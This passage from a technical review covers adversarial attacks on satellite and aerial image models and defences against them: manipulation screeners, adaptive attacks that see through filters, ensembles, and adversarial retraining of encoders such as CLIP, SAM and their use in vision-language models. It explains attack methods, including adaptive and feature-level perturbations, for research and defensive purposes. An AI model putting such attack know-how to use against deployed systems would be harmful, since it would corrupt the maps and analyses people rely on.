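Under these assumptions, an analyst would open more than 20 authentic images for every manipulated one, whatever the type of manipulation. Lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce this ratio substantially, while improving the detection rate would hardly change it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 62% of the alarms for pixel perturbations would be false. If the rate stayed at 2% but 1 image in 100 were manipulated, 77% would be false.

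A benchmark can easily hide the problem, because researchers often use similar numbers of authentic and perturbed images. With equal numbers, only about 3% of the same screener's alarms would be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate is also hardest for pixel perturbations. If a screener confuses them with authentic images, a stricter alarm threshold will let more of them through, and at the assumed detection rate it already misses 40 out of 100.

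The false-alarm rate may rise when a user switches to another satellite. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors of generated and edited overhead images but does not cover pixel perturbations. The two largest existing training sets contain 500,000 and 1,000,000 fakes, but each takes its real images from a single collection. A detector trained on one of them can learn the look of that collection and flag authentic images from elsewhere. In the paper's tests, such detectors did much worse on new data. The paper's own dataset has only 18,410 images, but its real images come from six collections and its fakes from a range of generators and editing methods. Detectors trained on it performed best on other datasets.

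An attacker can also target the screener. Arndt and colleagues describe one detector that relies on a frozen CLIP encoder and another on a frozen DINOv3. An attacker with the same encoder could move a fake image's features towards those of real images, as in GeoThreat. If the screener and the mapping model shared an encoder, one perturbation might affect both.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

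Most tests of a filter g attack the classifier f alone and add the filter afterwards. But what the user runs is the two together, f(g(x)). An adaptive attack therefore solves a different problem:

maximise the average of L( f(g(x + δ)), y ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here the average is over any random choices the filter makes. The linear example from the beginning shows why this matters. Suppose the score starts at 1.0, the same 150,528 pixel values have weights of 0.001 with random signs, and the budget is 6/255. Without a filter, an attack can shift the score by 3.54. Now suppose the filter replaces each 2 x 2 pixel block in every colour channel with its average and leaves the clean score unchanged.

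| Attack | Shift of the score | Score after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.54 | −2.54 | wrong |
| Filter, attacker unaware of it | 0.89 | 0.11 | correct |
| Filter, attacker aware of it | 1.33 | −0.33 | wrong |

The attacker who is unaware of the filter moves each pixel according to its own weight, and most of these changes cancel within a block. The aware attacker moves all four pixels of a block in the direction of their combined weight, so nothing cancels. The filter still removes more than 60% of the attack's strength, but a tester who used only the unaware attacker would have concluded that the filter saved the image. FogFool tends to produce smooth patterns, which is a step towards the aware attacker, but it does not compute the fog through a filter.

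Real filters hinder an attacker who knows about them by interfering with the gradient. JPEG rounds values, so a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is zero. A purifier adds new noise on each run, so the gradient from one run may be misleading for the next. A long chain of denoising steps can make the gradient unstable or require too much computation to obtain it. Researchers call these problems obfuscated gradients, and they have repeatedly found defences that seemed strong only because the standard attack lacked a useful gradient. A tester can often solve this by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step or by averaging over many runs. Researchers studying adaptive attacks add that no fixed procedure suits every defence, so the tester has to study how each one works and design the attack to match.

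None of the studies of repaired images described here tested a defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get around that defence. The FogFool tests applied JPEG and smoothing to finished adversarial images. Yu and colleagues computed their white-box attacks on the classifier without the purifier. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but describe no such attack on their own. They doubled the attack budget to 8/255 and took the results as a sign of resistance to adaptive attacks, but a larger budget doesn't give the attacker any information about the defence. The two screening benchmarks tested unfamiliar manipulations, which is a fairer test than using familiar ones, but they didn't search for images that the screener misses.

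All the accuracies in this section for filtered, purified or corrected images are therefore upper limits on the accuracy against an attacker who knew of the defence. Without the missing tests, it is impossible to say how much lower that accuracy would be.

The amount of computation those tests need varies widely. A 10-step attack on a classifier alone needs 10 forward and backward passes through the network. Adding a purifier with 50 denoising steps, and averaging over 10 random runs at each attack step, raises that to 5,000 passes through the diffusion model per image. JPEG compression adds almost no computation. The correction for CLIP uses only four steps, so an adaptive attack on it would need roughly 50 passes. With GeoChat's public encoder, a tester could run that attack on a single graphics card.

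## Ensembles of aerial image recognisers

An ensemble combines the answers of several models that process the same image. This can defend against attacks because an image altered to fool one model may not fool the others. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology tested ensembles on aerial images in two 2023 studies, with drones in mind. They used ordinary task-specific classifiers, so their results are now mostly of historical interest, but the reasoning applies to ensembles of any kind of model.

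### Voting, averaging and disagreement

In a majority vote, each model names one class and the class with the most votes wins. Averaging takes the mean of the models' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest mean. Averaging can fail where voting succeeds, because one confidently wrong model can outweigh two correct but less confident ones. Suppose an image shows a harbour, and two models give "harbour" 60% and "car park" 40%, but an attack has made a third model give them 2% and 98%. Harbour wins the vote by two to one, but the averages are 40.7% for harbour and 59.3% for car park, so averaging picks the wrong class.

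If each of three voters fails independently on a share p of the attacked images, the majority fails whenever two or three of them do:

majority failure rate = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Failure rate of each voter | How the voters fail | Failure rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | independently | 21.6% |
| 30% | always on the same images | 30% |
| 60% | independently | 64.8% |

Voting helps only if the members fail on fewer than half of the attacked images and at least partly on different ones. If independent members fail on more than half, their vote is worse than a single model.

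Disagreement between the members can also signal a possible attack. If three members each fail independently on 30% of attacked images, all three are right on 34.3% and all three are wrong on 2.7%. They disagree on the other 63%, which a person could inspect. If the members always failed together and gave the same wrong label, they would never disagree, and this check would miss every attack.

Ordinary mistakes also trigger the alarm. Three models that are each right on 96% of clean images, with independent errors, would disagree on 11.5% of them. The real figure is probably lower because the models tend to fail on the same difficult images. Even so, as with the screeners described earlier, most alarms could be false.

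### Why members fail together

Ensemble members trained on the same images may rely on the same fragile cues, so a perturbation that disrupts those cues can mislead them all. Members with the same architecture also process images in similar ways. Members built on one frozen encoder have the most in common, and a single perturbation that changes the encoder's output can affect every head.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, by Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, gives a rough idea of how much architecture affects the transfer of perturbations between models. Perturbations computed on either of the two state-space models, ChangeMamba and FoBa, lowered the other's score by 10% to 12%. Between HRSCD4 and any other model, the loss never exceeded 1.1% in either direction. All six models were trained on the same datasets, so shared training data alone did not make the perturbations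 transfer well. The researchers describe the link between related encoders and stronger transfer as an association. They tested no attacks designed to transfer, so they warn against treating weak transfer as security.

An attacker who knows the members doesn't need transfer at all. The attacker can maximise the average loss of all M members:

maximise (1/M) · Σₘ L(fₘ(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

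GeoThreat does much the same with its surrogates, but here the attacker uses the real members. The earlier linear example shows how much a defender can still gain. Suppose three models each give an image a score of 1.0, and each has 150,528 weights of size 0.001. The table shows their average score after an attack, where a score below zero is an error. The three models are identical in the first row, while the signs of their weights are unrelated in the other rows.

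| Members and attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical members | −0.18 | −1.36 |
| Unrelated members, attack computed on one | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated members, attack computed on the average | 0.41 | −0.18 |

If the three members are unrelated, their weights all have the same sign at a quarter of the pixel values. At the rest, one weight has the opposite sign to the other two, which leaves a third of the full effect. The attack on the average is therefore half as strong as on a single model, and the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large. At 4/255, a tester who attacked only one member would wrongly conclude that the ensemble was safe. Adding members brings diminishing returns, since halving the effect again takes roughly four times as many.

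### Six networks, attacked one at a time

The earlier of the two drone studies, *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition* (Lu, Sun and Xu, 2023), averaged six classifiers with equal weights. Three were ResNets of different depths and three were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. All six had the same training images and settings, so they differed mainly in architecture. The researchers chose this mix because PGD examples computed on a ResNet did much less harm to ViTs than to other convolutional networks, and vice versa.

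The experiments used four datasets, two of aerial scenes (UCM and AID) and two of radar images of vehicles and ships. Six attacks were computed on ResNet-18, then again on one of the ViTs. Four of the attacks had full access to the chosen network, and two could only query it. The success rate was the share of all test images that a model misclassified, including any it would have got wrong without an attack.

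The ensemble did best against FGSM on UCM, where it misclassified 9.5% of the images altered to fool ResNet-18, or about 40 out of 420. The researchers treated an error rate below 30% as acceptable. The ensemble achieved this in 15 of 24 combinations of attack and dataset when the attacks targeted ResNet-18, and in 14 of 24 when they targeted the ViT. The undefended networks generally had very high error rates, but in one test on radar images of vehicles, the ensemble did worse than the undefended ViT.

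The attacker knew at most one of the ensemble's six members and never attacked their average, so these figures measure transfer to the other five members, not white-box robustness. The ensemble performed about as well as adversarially retrained networks, but those networks were also tested on examples precomputed on the undefended models, so the comparison can't show which method would do better against an attacker who knew about the defence.

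The ensemble also needed far more computation than ResNet-18 alone.

| | ResNet-18 | All six members |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 11.7 million | 562 million |
| Operations per image | 2 billion | 102 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 45 MB | 2.0 GB |

The largest ViT accounts for 60% of the operations, although it was the least accurate member on clean UCM images. Lu, Sun and Xu acknowledge that some of these networks are too large for drones and suggest smaller replacements. Their approach has the advantage of using existing models without retraining them. The six members together have slightly fewer weights than the larger version of Prithvi.

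### Attacking every member at once

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences combine to make a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked, and defeated all three by slightly changing images of handwritten digits and small photographs.

One ensemble combined a general classifier with 20 specialists, each trained to distinguish only some of the ten digits. For every image attacked, He's team found a change that made the general classifier and every specialist able to choose the target digit agree on it. Because they agreed on the wrong digit, checking for disagreement would not have detected the attack. The changes were on average 81% larger than for a single classifier.

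Another combination, feature squeezing, applies one classifier to the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The attack succeeded on every photograph. The average disagreement was 0.168 for attacked photographs and 0.225 for unaltered ones, so the attacked photographs would have appeared less suspicious by this measure.

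The third combination rejected a photograph if any of three detectors flagged it. Evading all three required a change 60% larger than fooling an undefended network, but the typical change per pixel value rose only from about 0.5 to 0.8 brightness steps out of 255. He et al. suggest that the detectors share weaknesses. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another in 96% of cases, but examples made to evade the second evaded the first in only 21%. The combinations therefore made attacks harder, but not by enough to rely on.

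### Training the members to differ

Supporters of ensembles reply that two or three weak defences are too few and too similar. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes many classifiers, each trained on a differently transformed copy of the data, so they are less likely to share weaknesses. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) gives each member a different subset of the input features and randomly selects several members for each prediction. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), an ensemble that selected randomly among ViTs trained on encrypted photographs withstood two attacks that had defeated a fixed ensemble. An attacker who knew every model in the pool could still optimise against their average, as with the random filters discussed earlier.

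Diversity training instead penalises members for sharing weaknesses. In the second drone study, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Aerial Image Recognition Based on Reactive-Proactive Defense Framework*, developed a version that adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

training loss = ordinary loss + a · (alignment of the members' gradients) + b · (size of the gradients)

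The first penalty pushes the members' gradients towards right angles to each other, so that a small step that harms one member has little effect on the others. The second makes every member less sensitive to small changes. The researchers call the method loss-field training because it measures the gradients at the original image and at several points along an attack's path.

They compared it with three older methods. ADP makes the members spread their probability differently among the wrong classes, DVERGE gives them different vulnerabilities, and TRS diversifies their gradients and makes the models smoother. Each ensemble had three ResNet-18 networks with different random starting weights. This time the attacker had full access to the ensemble. The table shows accuracy on UCM.

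| Attack | Ordinary training | ADP | DVERGE | TRS | Loss-field training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 49.5% | 51.4% | 71.7% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 11.0% | 18.8% | 40.2% | 24.3% | 47.4% |
| MIM, 8/255 | 13.6% | 24.5% | 29.8% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 2.1% | 7.4% | 17.6% | 5.2% | 20.5% |

The ordinary ensemble, whose networks differed only in their starting weights, had little protection against PGD, which reduced its accuracy to 11%. The published tables include no single ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether this ensemble was any better than one network. Diversity training clearly helped, but it lowered clean accuracy on UCM by at least 10 points. On images of ships, loss-field training lowered clean accuracy by only 4 points and raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 6.7% to 31.4%.

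The real robust accuracy is probably lower than these figures. MIM, an iterated attack with momentum, damaged the loss-field ensemble more than PGD did at 8/255, so the ensemble's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 43.3%. All six attacks in the study relied on gradients, which loss-field training is designed to shrink. A query-only attack, like the two in the earlier study, would have been a useful check.

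Both studies also combined detectors that look for unusual features inside the networks. In the first study, the combination usually beat the best single detector. For FGSM on UCM, it had a 94% chance of rating an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, compared with 90% for the best single detector. For the CW attack on AID, however, the combination did slightly worse, at 84% compared with 86%. The second study reports some of the same scores on UCM for a detector built on different networks, so the two studies may not be independent evidence.

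Lu, Sun and colleagues then put a detector in front of an adversarially retrained ensemble. They tested it on 2,000 clean AID images and 2,000 altered with PGD computed on an ordinary ensemble. The detector missed 115 attacked images, but the ensemble classified 47 of those correctly, so only 68 (3.4% of the attacked images) got through with a wrong label. However, the detector's overall accuracy of 88.85% implies that it also rejected 331 clean images, about one in six. The attacker knew nothing about the detector or the retraining, so the results could be much worse against one who did.

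The detector took about 86 milliseconds per image and the loss-field ensemble about 15, measured on desktop graphics cards rather than drone hardware. Diversity training adds no computation after training, but running three members takes about three times as much computation as running one. The attacker's computation grows at the same rate, but only for the images they alter, while the defender has to run every member on every image.

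### Combining geospatial encoders

Recent work combines geospatial encoders mainly to improve accuracy. *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025) joins the features of Prithvi and Hiera, a general vision encoder, and describes such ensembles as largely unexplored. *Better Together* (2026) combines four models that produce features for places on Earth, including AlphaEarth, and the combination beats the best single model on four of six tasks. A short search found no studies that attack ensembles of geospatial foundation models, and models that complement each other on clean data may still fail together under attack.

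Some of these ensembles also have members that share training data or architecture. Three of the four encoders in *Geospatial Foundational Embedder* (2025) had been fine-tuned on the same satellite dataset. *Remote Sensing Image Classification Using Deep Ensemble Learning* (2026) averages the predictions of models that each combine a ViT with a convolutional network. These models all use the same ViT design, so an attack on it could affect every prediction.

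Prithvi and Hiera are a more promising pair because they learned from very different images. However, joining their features is a riskier design than voting. In a majority vote among three models, a fooled member has only one vote. A linear head that receives joined features adds up the contributions of both encoders:

score = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + constant

If an attacker moves Prithvi's features far enough, the head can give the wrong answer even when Hiera's features haven't changed. Both encoders are public, so the attacker could also target them together through the colour bands they share.

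## Adversarial retraining, from scene classifiers to large encoders

In adversarial retraining, developers train or fine-tune a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) calls it the standard way to make a model robust, because stronger attacks later broke many of the alternatives. However, adversarial retraining needs a great deal of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

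### The nested training problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial retraining looks for weights that make it small on the worst image within the attacker's budget:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The inner part is the attack, usually PGD, which searches for harmful perturbations to each batch of images while the weights stay fixed. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered images. The next batch needs a new search because the new weights have different weaknesses. RemoteShield's training had no inner search because its fog was random.

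The earlier linear example shows why robustness can lower clean accuracy. An attacker can exploit every pixel value with a nonzero weight, even one that hardly helps on clean images. With the same weights and a budget of 2/255, suppose that 10,000 informative pixel values contribute 0.7 of the clean score of 1.0, and the other 140,528 contribute 0.3.

| Pixel values the model uses | Clean score | Shift under attack | Attacked score |
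|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 1.0 | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| The 10,000 informative ones | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Ignoring the weak pixel values lowers the probability the model gives the correct class from 73% to 67% on the clean image, but raises it from 45% to 65% under attack. Adversarial retraining pushes a model towards this kind of trade-off. Deep networks are far more complicated, but most of the results below show a similar trade-off.

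### What the inner search costs

Adversarial training with ten attack steps per batch adds ten forward and backward passes to each weight update, so it takes about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training.

Zhao and Bagchi measured the time with seven attack steps. They fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a general image encoder, on everyday photographs using one graphics card.

| Weights trained | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
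|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours | 6.0 |
| Head only | 0.71 hours | 11.98 hours | 16.9 |

Counting passes would give a ratio of 8 for the first row. The measured ratio is probably lower because an attack step needs gradients for the image but not for the weights. In the second row, ordinary training takes little compute because no gradient has to pass back through the frozen encoder. The attack still requires gradients back to the pixels, so training only a small head saves little compute during adversarial retraining.

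Pretraining the larger version of Prithvi adversarially from scratch would take about 640,000 GPU-hours instead of 58,000, assuming adversarial training requires eleven times the computation. Fine-tuning an existing encoder is far more realistic.

### Early tests on scene classifiers

Xu, Du and Zhang published the first tests on overhead images in 2020, in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks for Remote Sensing Scene Classification*. *GeoThreat* credits this work with the first systematic assessment of the threat to scene classifiers, covering targeted and untargeted attacks. Retraining made the classifiers much more resistant, but the defence was tested only against FGSM.

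High accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence that a retrained network is robust. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255, it had almost no accuracy under PGD. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to withstand the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. The 2020 classifiers may not have had this fault, but FGSM tests alone could not have revealed it.

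Later researchers tried to reduce the drop in accuracy on clean images and the need for labelled ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) describes RSAT, a method that first trains a network on clean images, then uses a loss that covers both clean and adversarial images. Other teams added unlabelled images through self-supervised learning or trained a generator to produce the perturbations. All of this work concerned task-specific networks, so it provides little guidance on how to retrain a large encoder that many users share.

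### One-step retraining during transfer

Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM was much safer for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. They started with two general encoders, Swin and ViT, that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. They fine-tuned these on five sets of photographs, generating adversarial examples with either FGSM or seven-step PGD.

With FGSM, each batch needs two passes instead of eight, and the measured training time fell to about a quarter. On the Swin encoder, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was on average 0.39 points lower than after PGD training at a budget of 4/255, and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Clean accuracy was slightly higher. The researchers also ran AutoAttack on two of the datasets, where the average gaps were no more than about half a point.

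These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the highest robust accuracy a model reached on the test images during training. A user would have to choose when to stop training without seeing those images. The same selection rule applied to both methods, so it should have affected the gap between them less than the figures themselves.

When the researchers used the method to retrain all the weights at a larger perturbation budget of 16/255, catastrophic overfitting returned and robust accuracy fell 10 points below that of PGD training. At 24/255, neither method worked.

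The choice of weights to retrain often mattered more than the choice of attack. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for Swin after PGD training at 8/255. The Dogs dataset contains dog photographs sorted by breed, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

| Weights retrained | Dogs, clean / robust | CIFAR-10, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.3% / 24.5% | 91.5% / 60.1% |
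| Head only | 88.0% / 34.2% | 85.5% / 35.2% |
| Small added layers (adapters) and head | 85.0% / 36.8% | 92.1% / 58.9% |

The dog photographs resemble the images in ImageNet, so the encoder's existing features suited them, and retraining everything probably damaged those features. The tiny CIFAR-10 pictures are less like ImageNet, and a frozen encoder did much worse on them. Satellite images are probably closer to the CIFAR-10 case. Adapters worked well on both datasets, so they are a sensible first choice for a land-cover classifier.

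All these results depended on an encoder that was robust before fine-tuning. A user of Prithvi or SatMAE would first need a robust version of that encoder, so the fourfold saving may not apply to the published weights.

### Robust SAM and its 512 parameters

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, changed only a tiny part of the Segment Anything Model, the source of the encoder in the SAM-Road attack described earlier. They chose the convolutional layers at the end of its encoder and split each layer's weight matrix W into three parts:

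W = U · P · Vᵀ

The matrices U and V hold patterns that the layer detects and produces, and the diagonal matrix P holds singular values that set the strength of each pattern. Long and colleagues froze U and V and trained only P, adjusting 512 parameters in a model with about 94 million. They used adversarial examples made from VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

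A user prompts SAM by marking the object with a point or a box. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 100. The team designed its own attack to work for both kinds of prompt. COCO is another set of photographs, and SA-1B is SAM's original training dataset.

| Images | Under attack, before → after | Clean with box prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
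| VOC | 6.4 → 35.0 | 87.1 → 80.9 |
| COCO | 5.9 → 29.6 | 78.8 → 64.2 |
| SA-1B | 8.1 → 36.0 | 94.0 → 74.0 |

The abstract reports an improvement of at least 15% under attack, and the published table shows larger gains of 20 to 30 points across three attacks and four datasets. On clean images, however, scores with box prompts fell on every dataset, by as much as 20 points on SA-1B. Clean scores with point prompts rose by about 17 points on VOC and COCO, perhaps because a single point is ambiguous and the model learned from VOC which object users usually mean.

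With box prompts, the other ways of adapting SAM reduced scores on clean images more than Robust SAM did. LoRA, for example, reduced the SA-1B score from 94.0 to 58.0, although it beat Robust SAM under two of the three attacks on that dataset.

Long and colleagues appear to have trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples rather than generating new ones against the current weights at each update. They also don't say whether they recomputed the attacks on the adapted model for the test. If they didn't, the scores under attack measure resistance to perturbations designed for the old weights, and an attacker with access to the new weights might do much better.

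Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) did recompute the attack in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*. They applied the same method to SAM 2.1, a successor that follows an object through a video. They trained it on Long's attack and tested it with their own, which draws the model towards other objects in the scene. Tracking quality, the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, was 0.836 on clean video.

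| Attack | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video altered, 8/255 | 0.420 | 0.515 | 23% |
| First frame only altered, 4/255 | 0.076 | 0.129 | 7% |

The retrained model recovered much less than would be expected from Robust SAM's own figures. The two evaluations differed in several ways, including the model, the task, the type of attack and the attacker's knowledge of the defence, so the recomputed attack may explain only part of the gap. Even so, Gebremedhin's figures are a better guide for anyone who plans to publish a retrained encoder, because an attacker could download it too. The published comparison doesn't give the retrained model's clean score, which might be below 0.836.

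### Robust CLIP encoders on satellite images

The nearest direct evidence on satellite images comes from *Robust CLIP* (2024), which tested retrained versions of the encoder type in GeoChat. One retraining method, TeCoA, uses labelled photographs and teaches the encoder to match an attacked image with the text for its correct class. The other, FARE, needs no labels. It takes the original encoder's features as the target:

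minimise over φ: the average over x of [ max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. If training succeeds, the new encoder's features for an attacked image stay close to those the original encoder produces for the clean image. Existing heads and language models can then use the new encoder without being retrained.

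CLIP was retrained on ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 2/255 or 4/255, then tested on EuroSAT's satellite images without any training on them. The attacks had full access to the retrained encoders.

| Encoder and training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 26.1% | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 25.4% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
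| TeCoA, 4/255 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 18.3% | 12.8% | 11.1% |

The retrained encoders lost 37 to 44 points of clean accuracy. The best result under attack was hardly better than guessing, which gives about 10%. A model that labeled every image "forest" would also score about 10% under any attack, because its answer would never change. All four encoders would be useless for mapping land cover without further training.

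The averages over all 13 test datasets look much better. FARE trained at 2/255 lost only 6 points of clean accuracy on average and kept 43% accuracy under an attack of the same size. Most of these datasets contain ordinary photographs, so a tester who read only the averages would miss the failure on satellite images.

One likely cause is that FARE keeps the new features close to the old ones only for the photographs used in retraining. Its loss is not computed on satellite images, so it does not penalize the encoder for discarding details that distinguish crops from pasture. If this is right, running FARE on satellite images instead of ImageNet should preserve much more accuracy. Training a head on labelled EuroSAT images might also recover some of the lost accuracy.

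*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), which uses richer text descriptions than class names, improved the balance between clean accuracy and robustness on average. Its two main versions had average clean accuracies of about 55% and 56% on datasets that included EuroSAT, and were 16 to 17 points more robust than FARE at a budget of 1/255. FARE still had the highest clean accuracy. The earlier averages represented EuroSAT badly, so these averages are a poor guide to the newer method's performance on land cover.

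Adversarial retraining does not lower clean accuracy on every task. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders could judge which of two pictures looks more like a third. Retrained versions of CLIP agreed with people 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the originals, even on clean images. Robust encoders might therefore be better suited to finding similar-looking scenes than to detecting small differences between crops, although the tests included no aerial images.

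### Putting a robust encoder into a vision-language model

*Robust CLIP* also replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and left the rest unchanged. The attacker tried to make the model output an exact sentence, which is a stricter goal than GeoThreat's goal of a similar description. At a budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder and none succeeded against any of the retrained encoders. At 4/255, 2% to 3% of attempts succeeded against the encoders trained at 2/255, and none succeeded against those trained at 4/255.

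The researchers ran the attack for 10,000 steps and found it much less effective with only 500, so a short test would have underestimated the original model's weakness. The robust encoders also resisted perturbations computed on a different vision-language model that used the original CLIP, but they did not test transfer from one robust encoder to another.

GeoChat was trained with its CLIP encoder frozen, so a robust encoder of the same design might replace it with little or no retraining. GeoChat's developers would first need to check the model's answers on clean images. On a test of whether LLaVA describes objects that are not in the picture, the average score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to between 72.2 and 80.8 with the retrained ones. The EuroSAT results suggest that the loss could be greater on satellite images. The LLaVA tests also used perturbation budgets of at most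 a quarter of GeoThreat's 16/255, so they don't show whether the swap would stop that attack.

### Larger budgets and unfamiliar attacks

A model retrained for one attack budget can lose accuracy quickly at a larger one. FARE trained at 2/255 averaged 43.1% accuracy under attack at that budget, but 20.5% at twice that budget. Retraining for a larger budget improves accuracy under the stronger attack but usually lowers clean accuracy further. FogFool's fog can change a pixel by about eight times the largest budget used in the CLIP training.

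Adversarial retraining can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training, but unevenly. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, then tested it against attacks that limit the total size of the change. On one set of image comparisons, a large encoder retrained with FARE scored 52.2% under the new attack, compared with 0.0% for the original. On another set, which used damaged image patches, the retrained encoder scored only 4.9%.

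*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) found a similar weakness in segmentation. Its attack targets the middle-layer features of a surrogate network instead of the network's final labels. The attack pushes these features away from their clean values and makes the features of separate objects in the same class less similar. In an aerial image, for example, it might do this to two identical warehouses.

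The FSPGD paper tested the attack on convolutional segmentation networks that had already undergone adversarial training, using everyday photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the overlap with the true map for two versions of PSPNet after standard adversarial training. The surrogate was a different network, DeepLabv3.

| Retrained network | Clean | PGD | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
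| PSPNet with ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 69.2 | 57.8 |
| PSPNet with ResNet-101 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 51.9 |

PGD lowered the scores of both retrained networks by about 4 points, while FSPGD lowered them by 16 and 24 points, so a tester who used only PGD would have missed most of the loss. Retraining still helped a great deal. Without it, FSPGD reduced the score of a PSPNet with ResNet-101 from 78.4 to 11.4.

FSPGD was not always the strongest attack. On one retrained DeepLabv3 network, FSPGD perturbations from a PSPNet surrogate left an overlap of 67.0, while PGD lowered it to 62.3. A test of a retrained model should include both attacks.

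Park and colleagues also used FSPGD for retraining. A PSPNet trained on PGD examples scored 39.7 under PGD and 23.9 under FSPGD. When they trained it on FSPGD examples instead, it scored 55.4 under PGD and 53.1 under FSPGD. But all these attacks were generated on surrogate models, so an attacker with the retrained network's own weights could probably lower its scores further.

### Whether robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning

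Most users would download a robust encoder and fine-tune it on clean images, because attacking every batch takes so much longer. If they keep the encoder frozen and train a linear head, the head can change its score under attack by only a limited amount:

|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖z′ − z‖

Here w is the head's weights, z the clean features and z′ the attacked ones. A robust encoder keeps z′ close to z, but a head with large weights can still magnify a small shift into an error. If the user also fine-tunes the encoder with ordinary training, the loss no longer includes a term that keeps the features stable under attack.

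Croce and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune encoders on clean images to compare images, then tested them in a filter that sorts web images as safe or unsafe. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, twice that used in robust training. Each cell gives the share of images that the filter sorted correctly, first clean and then under attack.

| Encoder | Safe images | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, after LoRA | 86.2% / 0.6% | 76.2% / 6.5% |
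| FARE, before LoRA | 88.6% / 50.6% | 92.2% / 75.0% |
| FARE, after LoRA | 78.4% / 57.1% | 85.0% / 78.8% |

LoRA preserved the robustness in this test, and accuracy under attack rose slightly, but clean accuracy was 7 to 10 points lower. The robustness probably survived because LoRA changes the encoder so little.

Full fine-tuning is riskier because, as Zhao and Bagchi note, some robustness can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but high robustness on the new task still requires fine-tuning with adversarial examples. In the earlier tests by Pulfer and colleagues, full fine-tuning changed an encoder's weights enough that most attacks computed on the public copy failed. A change that large could also undo robustness built into the published weights. A user who fine-tunes a whole encoder for flood mapping should therefore measure the finished model's robustness again.

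### The missing geospatial encoder

No one appears to have published an adversarially retrained geospatial foundation model. Li and colleagues reviewed earlier work on robustness in remote sensing and found only studies of task-specific models.

FARE would be a natural method to try on Prithvi, because it needs no labels and Prithvi's archive has millions of unlabelled samples. The developers would have to choose budgets and dates for the inner attack, as they would for a test. If they used ten attack steps and ran the equivalent of 1% of the original pretraining, retraining the larger model would take roughly 6,400 GPU-hours. The figure might be higher, because the encoder didn't process many of the patches during pretraining but would have to process all of them in an attack on complete images.

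Researchers could compare the retrained encoder with the original on a flood map and a crop map, first on clean images and then under attacks recomputed for the new weights. Retraining a second copy on everyday photographs, using only the colour bands, would show whether the choice of training images caused the collapse on EuroSAT. Each copy would also need a test after ordinary fine-tuning, since most users would fine-tune it before using it.

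## How the US geospatial intelligence agency vets imagery models

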